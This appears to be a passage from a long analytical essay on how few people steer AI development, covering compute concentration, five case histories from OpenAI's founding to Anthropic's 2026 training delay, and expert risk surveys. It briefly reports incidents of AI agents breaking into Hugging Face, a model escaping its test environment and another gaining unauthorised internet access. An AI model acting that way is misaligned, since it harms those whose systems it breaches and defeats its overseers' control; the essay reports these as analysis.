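Open-weight models limit what a few labs can control. The best ones are some months behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a short lead for companies with so much more compute. Wheatley overstates how close they are by writing that Chinese companies have used open-weight models to match those two labs. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. American labs therefore have much more control over which capabilities appear first than over which are available a year later.

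Share of compute is a poor measure of influence. Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's compute, so they add only about 0.0025 (0.05 squared) to the index. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at just 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. But when a Chinese lab releases a strong model for free, it can change what criminals, researchers and competing companies around the world can do.

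In the United States, lawmakers and courts also have some influence. Congress is deadlocked on AI, but state legislatures have passed laws, which Duball describes as mostly about narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a group of lawyers brought a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Anthropic warned potential investors that it too could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Judges control no chips, but they can make some risks expensive for AI companies, although they usually act only after the harm has happened.

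Investors could also slow the labs down by refusing to pay for more data centres. Epoch AI estimated in May that spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year and already took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Political donations are far smaller. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is about a two-thousandth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. It is hard to know what the donation changed, but it could affect federal policy far more than the same sum spent on chips.

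The evidence on how much power employees have is mixed, but they can leave more easily than they can get their employer to act on their concerns. Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay, so the most sought-after staff have bargaining power. But Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

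### The answer depends on the decision

There is no single number of people who control AI, because different decisions need the agreement of different people. Releasing a model takes only one lab. SpaceXAI used about a third as much compute as OpenAI, but it can release a dangerous model without asking anyone. The concentration index is misleading for this decision, because the risk depends on how many labs have a model capable of doing a given harm. At least five labs do if the harm requires a frontier model, and more do if an older model is enough. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100s could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at the same time, so a company with a small fraction of that compute could train one.

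Anthropic can delay its own next training run, as it has just done, but it cannot stop all frontier training. Even if all five labs stopped, more than half of the world's AI compute would still be available to others. Cloud companies could refuse to rent to a lab, but they have unusual relationships with the labs they supply. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from Musk's company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore treats ownership and use as separate questions. A cloud company may also run a lab's model for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may then be unable to switch those chips to research.

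The American government has more reach than any of these companies. The five companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute are all American. Treating the government as a single actor with authority over all of that compute gives an index of at least 0.71², or 0.50, and an effective number of at most 2. But the president does not hold that authority alone, since Congress writes the laws and judges can block an order. Trump's influence has so far come more from refusing to act. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI's growth. An American ban would also not bind China, which could then catch up.

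The choice of count affects the few-actors claim, but less than one might expect. In the earlier example of advice to AI decision-makers, the advice would do harm 42 percent of the time if influence matched the five labs' shares of compute, and 29 percent of the time if it matched the shares of everyone in the world who uses AI compute (an effective number of 31).

Both figures assume that the actors respond independently, but Huang said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one". Even a modest correlation among their responses would remove most of the difference between the two figures.

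## Case histories: five AI decisions made by a few people

Concentration figures show how few people can steer AI, but not whether their personal choices have changed anything. Five decisions made between 2015 and 2026 help answer that. For each, we need to know who decided, what personal factor mattered, whether the effect was good or bad, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

A case history can show that one person's choice can change the course of a whole industry, but not how often this happens or whether such choices did more good than harm overall. Suppose AI leaders make 1,000 major decisions, and 20 of those decisions depend on somebody's personality. Journalists will mostly write about those 20 because they make better stories, and readers will conclude that nearly all major decisions depend on personality.

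Hindsight makes these decisions harder to judge. The founding of OpenAI looks important because the company became so large, while nobody writes about a lab that began with the same hopes and closed after two years. People also remember their own motives in ways that suit them, so emails from the time are better evidence than testimony ten years later.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the new lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide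 how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it. By November they were planning a board with a different set of members, but still no more than five.

Musk gives a very personal reason for taking part. He testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI when he said this, and he runs a competing lab. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had simply lost a power struggle. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

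Musk's fear was real, whatever part the insult played. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Tom's Hardware also reports that he worried DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship.

This fear brought in money and recruits. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever others did not. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers to everyone OpenAI had hired. He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to phone anyone wavering. In a later message that Fortune (2026) found in the trial evidence, Altman seemed to credit Musk with OpenAI's existence.

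Musk's own donations came to about $38 million, far below the sum he wanted to announce. The urn example assumed that OpenAI could afford a thousand draws without Open Philanthropy's grant. If donors delivered only $100 million, enough for a hundred draws, the grant's thirty extra draws would raise the chance of a breakthrough from 63 to 73 percent, and critics of the grant would have a stronger case.

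The argument for starting OpenAI was that a second strong lab would stop any one company from controlling AI. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a single bad actor in check. But within a month of the launch, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it attracted researchers, but that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building powerful AI. Other founders would have faced the same doubt about openness, because it concerned who might copy dangerous research.

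Without OpenAI, Google would probably have kept its lead for longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015. But Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, so one of the chatbot's main components would have existed anyway. OpenAI more plausibly changed when the public got a powerful chatbot and how many companies then rushed to build one.

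OpenAI became a commercial company because the technology was expensive, not because of anyone's character. Roytburg notes that by 2017 its founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money to build advanced AI. Personalities did determine who would run the commercial company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and have majority control, and he nearly gained control of a lab intended to keep AI out of one person's hands. He lost that struggle and left in 2018.

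### The first investors in Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Distrust was again part of the reason. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, describes Amodei as deeply distrustful of Altman and eager to build powerful AI before reckless people do.

Two of Anthropic's first investors were Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and large donor to AI safety. Moskovitz reportedly invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who by then had married Amodei's sister, another founder. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

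Critics say these investors helped another company join the race. Tallinn has replied that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start otherwise. He thinks Amodei and the other founders preferred investors like him because they wanted to limit the profit motive's influence on their early strategy. He gives much of his wealth to AI safety, and expects his donations to be most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares should be worth most.

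This defence depends on Tallinn being replaceable. Suppose Anthropic's existence is worth either +100 or −100 units, nobody knows which, and the profits Tallinn gives away are worth +3. If there was a 90 percent chance that someone else would have supplied the money, his investment is responsible for a tenth of Anthropic's effect, so its total value is either +13 or −7. If the chance was 98 percent, the value is +5 or +1, so investing was right even if Anthropic does harm. The easier it was to replace Tallinn, the less it matters to his decision whether Anthropic is good for the world.

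But Tallinn's money may have mattered less than his concern for safety. Having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit people who cared about it too, an advantage venture capitalists could not have provided. Tallinn thinks this is plausible but unclear. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval and partly because owning shares might bias his judgement. Tallinn hesitated for similar reasons. He has since tried to imagine a world in which he declined, and does not think it is obviously better.

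The donations may also come too late. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Anthropic did not go public until November 2026. Tallinn has admitted that his policy does not work well if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

Tallinn has complained about sign uncertainty and says it often comes up when the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, debates what to support. Outside AI, he could not remember ever worrying that a start-up would do more harm than good. He has invested in both, so the comparison suggests that AI is unusual. But he also thinks investors hardly ever ask whether a company will do more harm than good. He recalled an event where technology executives talked about creating "externalities" (effects on people outside a deal) as if these could only be good. If social media investors had asked about harm as often as AI investors do, AI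 might seem less unusual.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He was chief executive again within a week. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) calls the episode "The Blip". The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four were Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. A majority required four votes, so any one of these four could have prevented the dismissal by voting against it.

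The main personal factor was trust. The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. These accounts come from people who fell out with him, but VandeHei mentions the same complaint from many former colleagues, who say he tells different people different things.

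If Altman's dismissal had lasted, it might have shown that a non-profit board could restrain the head of a leading lab. It could also have backfired in a way the board seems not to have expected, because more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were loyal to Altman, and they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If they had left, mostly the same people would have built similar models at a company where the non-profit had no say.

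Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. He, Toner and McCauley then lost their seats. Without the vote, Altman would still have been in charge, but with a board that included people willing to challenge him. So a decision that four people took to strengthen oversight probably weakened it.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant may have contributed to the crisis six years later. The grant came with a board seat, which Karnofsky held until 2021. Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and Karnofsky's presence may have made her appointment more likely. No grantmaker could have foreseen the crisis, and even someone who knew the whole chain of events would struggle to say whether it counts for or against the grant.

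### A governor's veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature can override a veto with two thirds of the votes in each house, but it had not done so for more than forty years, so in practice the decision was Newsom's alone.

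Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His political position probably mattered too. People widely expected him to run for president, technology companies are a large part of California's economy, and prominent members of his own party opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, but Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote that after amendments the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

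A year later Newsom signed SB 53, written by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns, but does not require a shutdown mechanism or outside audits. The veto did good if it led to a law that was easier to follow and copy, but harm if its main effect was to delay regulation by a year and lose the stronger requirements. SB 53 was in force in July 2026 but did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face that month. SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in either, because its main duties concerned mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

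If Newsom had signed SB 1047, other states might have copied it. Or a strict Californian law might have helped the campaign for federal *preemption*, which would stop states from making their own AI laws. Supporters of preemption made a serious attempt in 2025, when Congress had no AI safety law of its own to replace the state laws. Amodei opposed it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the idea absurd. The attempt failed, but it might have won more support if companies had been complaining about SB 1047. Even someone certain that Newsom would veto the bill could not have known whether the veto would help or harm.

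### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The aim was to make the model better aligned and harder to steal. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As a separate experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable.

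Amodei's personal history helps explain the decision. VandeHei reports that he used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and that his hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged the United States to build the bomb and then fought to restrain its use. But Amodei did not always favour slowing down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because of two developments that every other lab head could also see: AI had started to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do.

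The obvious danger of the delay is that a less careful lab will get ahead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used rough numbers to argue that Anthropic should not stop alone if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it moves quickly and a 60 percent chance when someone else does. To apply these figures to a short delay, suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first to build very powerful AI, and the delay raises its chance of doing so safely from 80 to 82 percent. The delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by less than about 4.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks OpenAI is just as careful as Anthropic has little reason to worry about the lost time.

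Anthropic's influence on other labs could also help or harm. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition then makes other companies adopt them. He tells people who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in it. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but replies that Anthropic also makes others race by trying to build superintelligence first.

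However, the delay may be too short to have a large effect in either direction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress that would have gone into the AI model in November will be ready in January.

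The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

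If these estimates are roughly right, the delay itself barely shortens Anthropic's lead and gives safety researchers elsewhere little extra time. Whether the delay does good then depends mostly on what the 100 reassigned employees achieve, how much harder the model becomes to steal, and whether other labs follow.

### Would someone else have done the same?

The structural reply to all these stories is that a different person in the same position would have made much the same choices. Competition selects leaders who race, because a founder who wants to go slowly attracts less money and fewer researchers, and soon no longer runs a frontier lab. Whoever holds the post also faces the same investors and rivals, which changes how they behave. If a leader still refuses to race, customers and staff can go elsewhere. On this view, the labs' responses in the formal model are highly correlated, so knowing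 about the individuals adds little.

VandeHei's portraits are good evidence for this, although they were meant to show how much personality matters. Altman is a salesman with a boundless belief in growth. Amodei fears a catastrophe. Hassabis, a scientist who shared a Nobel Prize, expected a group of scientists and world leaders to oversee AI's development and show it to the public only after solving the big problems. He also doubted that making models larger would work as well as it did. All three now run labs that train ever larger models and sell them as fast as they can. Hassabis's case is the strongest evidence because he had a different plan and gave it up. But the portraits summarize one journalist's view, and Roose wrote the book when everyone knew how the race had developed.

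In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, explained how competition could have such an effect. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition can make a version of this view true, though many scholars use the term only as a criticism. States and companies that reject a powerful technology tend to lose wars or customers, so in the long run only those that adopted it remain. Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most Western influence for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan industrialised and built a modern navy within a few decades.

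Dafoe argued that this leaves room for choice, depending on the scale we look at. Competition may settle whether a technology spreads around the world over fifty years, but people can still decide what one organisation does over the next six months. Most attempts to influence AI are about these smaller, short-term decisions, such as whether a lab secures a model before training it.

Selection also takes time. An airline that is too reckless or too timid eventually loses passengers to safer or cheaper rivals, but it can operate for years first. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, an unusually reckless leader might cause one before competition or the law removed him, and an unusually careful leader might prevent one before losing the lead. The structural reply is therefore weaker when the stakes are higher and there is less time for selection to work.

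People who believe in determinism may also help make it true. Altman thought in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and concluded that he should build it. Amodei still calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable" in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). When founders start a lab because they think someone will build AI anyway, they add another competitor, which gives the next founder more reason to think so too.

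### What the delay says about competition

Amodei's announcement contradicts a strict version of the structural reply, which predicts that no leading lab will choose to slow down while its rivals are close behind. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that no security incident had forced Anthropic to act. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was presenting a natural gap between training runs as caution. That is possible, but it would not explain why Anthropic moved so many employees.

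A looser version predicts that leaders can slow down only a little, and only when they lose little by it. The evidence fits this much better. A six-week delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 or 3 days gives up only about 6 percent as much time as it appears to. Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Similarly, he wrote in his September essay that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did, but that common limits on the pace of progress would need other companies and governments to agree. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted an exemption from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate.

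Other leaders have made similar choices. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after a model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI delayed training again in September after another model got unauthorised access to the internet. Altman made these decisions, though VandeHei portrays him as wanting to be biggest and fastest at almost any cost. He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the only well-known executive who publicly disagreed with the call for a slowdown that month. Huang's company sells the chips, so his position is easier to predict from his business than from his temperament. He still signed the voluntary safety accord at the White House later in September.

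The only difference left for personality to explain is that Amodei delayed without an incident, while Altman delayed after one. Personality may not explain even that, because Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's incidents.

It is also unclear how much investors punish caution. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement, after raising $81 billion from investors who wanted it to grow. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have noticed that the delay was small. But if shareholders don't mind short delays, other lab heads have more freedom than they claim, and their personal choices matter more than the structural reply implies.

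### Which cases resist the structural reply

The five cases differ in how much another person could have changed:

| Decision | What another person might have changed | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI | When Google got a serious rival, and who controlled it | Large language models and a need for commercial funding |
| Funding of Anthropic | Perhaps who wanted to work there | Similar funding from venture capitalists |
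| Dismissal of Altman | Whether the board acted at all | Resistance from staff and Microsoft |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Whether the stricter bill became law | Industry lobbying, and some weaker law later |
| Anthropic's training delay | Whether a lab slowed down without an incident of its own | Only short delays while rivals kept going |

The structural reply is weakest for the veto. Competition between AI companies does not determine who becomes governor, and if Newsom had signed the bill, no rival governor could have vetoed it instead. The legislature had already voted for it, so the pressures on Californian politicians did not all favor a veto. National officials can have similar power. In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh, which no competitor could have done.

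The structural explanation, that someone else would have done much the same, only partly fits the founding of OpenAI. Someone else might have started a rival to Google, but Musk's fear, money and fame are why it happened in 2015, with researchers who were hard to replace. A difference of a few years would matter a great deal if safety research needs time. Individuals chose to dismiss Altman, but structural forces determined how the dismissal ended. The structural explanation best fits the funding of Anthropic, and Tallinn himself gives it.

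These cases support part of the few-actors claim. One person's choice sometimes changed who controlled a lab or which bill became law, and an outsider could not easily have predicted that choice. But in most of them, the doubt about whether the effect was good came from questions about openness, regulation and racing that would have been just as hard if a thousand people had made the decision. The dismissal of Altman is the clearest exception. Whether it strengthened or weakened oversight depended on how Sutskever, the staff and Microsoft would react over a few days, and the four directors who voted for it misjudged those reactions.

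## Surveys, forecasts and war games on AI outcomes

OpenAI's directors saw the result of their decision within days, but most judgements about AI strategy take far longer to check. People therefore often have to rely on what specialists expect. Surveys can show whether specialists foresee both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and whether they disagree about which actions help.

### Extremes in both directions

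The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of AI experts in June 2025 and sends them new questions roughly every month. The panel's 339 members come from universities, AI companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

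In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

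| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the benefits of AI, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. With rapid progress, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Advanced economies would be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. But the experts expect people to be hardly any more satisfied with their lives.

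So the same experts expect faster progress to save many lives and to put many more at risk. In their forecasts, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of today's 8 billion people would kill 800 million, so the added risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Rapid progress would also prevent about 1.1 million deaths a year from the three diseases, or 55 million between 2050 and 2100 if that yearly figure stayed the same. This comparison leaves out longer lives and higher incomes, which would favour speed, and the possibility of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which would favour caution.

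This comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, and because a world with rapid AI progress might differ from a slow one in other ways. But it shows that someone could accept all of the panel's forecasts and still not know whether faster progress is good, even before considering who runs the labs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) nevertheless found that 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. That question measured only the size of AI's impact, not whether it would be good.

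*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an older and much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. The median probability was 10 percent for the best outcome and 5 percent for the worst, and 64 percent of researchers gave some probability to both. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5 percent or more.

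Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or something similar. This is good evidence against a biased sample, but it also means that many of the answers were quick guesses. In other parts of the survey, small changes in wording changed the answers a great deal. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116.

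### Disagreement is not a heavy tail

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost 100 percent. This range shows only that experts disagree, not that the future has a heavy tail, with rare extremes that dominate the average. Suppose that one forecaster in ten is certain of a catastrophe and the other nine are certain there won't be one. Their average forecast is 10 percent, the same as if all ten had said 10 percent, even though none of them thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

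The variance of a group's combined forecast has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

If a catastrophe counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the total variance is 0.09 in both cases. All of it comes from disagreement between people when everyone is certain, and from the uncertainty in each person's own forecast when everyone says 10 percent. Murphy and colleagues made a similar calculation for questions such as how many taxi rides driverless cars will provide. They found that 49 percent of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement between them.

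Disagreement between confident groups can look like uncertainty about whether a strategy helps or harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. A hypothetical law might cut this risk by a tenth but slow medical research, which both groups consider as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk. The law would be clearly good by the worried group's estimate, because it would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, and clearly bad by the sceptics' estimate, because it would cut the risk by only 0.012 points. A funder who trusted both groups equally might not know whether to support it.

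Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 7.8 percent of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts also knew the fewest concepts from safety research. Field suggests that explaining those concepts better would help, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn the concepts.

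Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score, but forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. According to Live Science, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that at the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model had reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

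This is a reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario, in which both the dangers and the benefits are larger. But the panel's published 23 percent for rapid progress can't be used directly as that weight, because it is the share of panellists whom experts expect to choose the rapid description in 2030, not the probability that the description will come true. The Forecasting Research Institute clarified this after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

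Political decisions can make a forecast out of date even faster. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but one government had come close to doing something that experts thought might take many years.

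### Do experts disagree about what helps?

Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35 percent, the current speed by 27 percent and faster progress by 39 percent. Grace and colleagues had told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so the split cannot be explained by fear that a careful lab would fall behind a reckless one, or by doubt about how a particular chief executive would respond.

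In late 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities ran a survey, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, on a much longer list of strategic goals. It contacted 229 people with knowledge of AI governance, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals". *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes such a goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an example.

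The announcement doesn't include the results, which Rethink Priorities put in a separate folder, asking readers to follow a policy on sharing them. At first people had to request access, but in July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly after reconsidering the risks and benefits and partly because the folder had reached its user limit. The public can therefore see that a large funder wanted help choosing goals, but not how far experts disagreed about them. The survey's organisers also had to judge whether publishing the answers would help or harm.

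In 2023, Open Philanthropy was considering a request for proposals to measure what language models can do in the real world. Better measurements might persuade people to take precautions in time, but they could also attract investment and help companies build stronger models. A programme officer asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI whether the request would do more good than harm. The Open Philanthropy officer wanted to know whether going ahead would mean acting against the judgement of most informed people, as in the unilateralist's curse.

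Thirty of them replied. Sixteen instinctively liked the idea, and eleven felt torn. But when asked for their considered view, 25 thought the request would do good or leaned that way, four had no idea, and only one leaned towards harm. So people can find a question difficult and still mostly agree on the answer. To one respondent, spending $5 million to train frontier models on games seemed bad, but experiments costing under $1 million were probably good. A funder can address that kind of doubt by changing the terms of the grant.

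The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The programme officer had proposed the project, had influence over funding in the field, and chose the people to ask. The poll was not anonymous, which may have discouraged criticism. The respondents had also all received the same summary of the arguments. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their average judgement was about as accurate as that of two independent people, according to the formula for actors who move together.

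### Why experts agree more about safety practices

Experts agreed much more about what AI labs should do day to day. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the results of a 2023 GovAI survey on 50 safety and governance practices, which 51 of 92 invited experts answered. On average, 85.2 percent agreed that labs should follow a given practice, and only 4.6 percent disagreed. About 98 percent supported testing models for dangerous capabilities and hiring outside auditors. Muehlhauser, who had described sign uncertainty as a common problem in AI governance grants, was among the respondents.

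The larger survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues, shows the same contrast, so it may not be due to the experts in the first survey being more like-minded than others. About 70 percent of those asked in the larger survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but respondents split almost evenly over the speed of progress. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but respondents disagreed about when to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. About half wanted it soon or as fast as possible, and most of the others wanted it eventually but not soon.

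Competition explains part of the difference. GovAI asked what labs in general should do, so respondents could assume that rivals would follow the same rules. The practices with the least support included notifying other labs before releasing a model and letting those labs' researchers examine it. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2 percent, on whether labs should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one. All three practices would directly affect a lab's position relative to its rivals.

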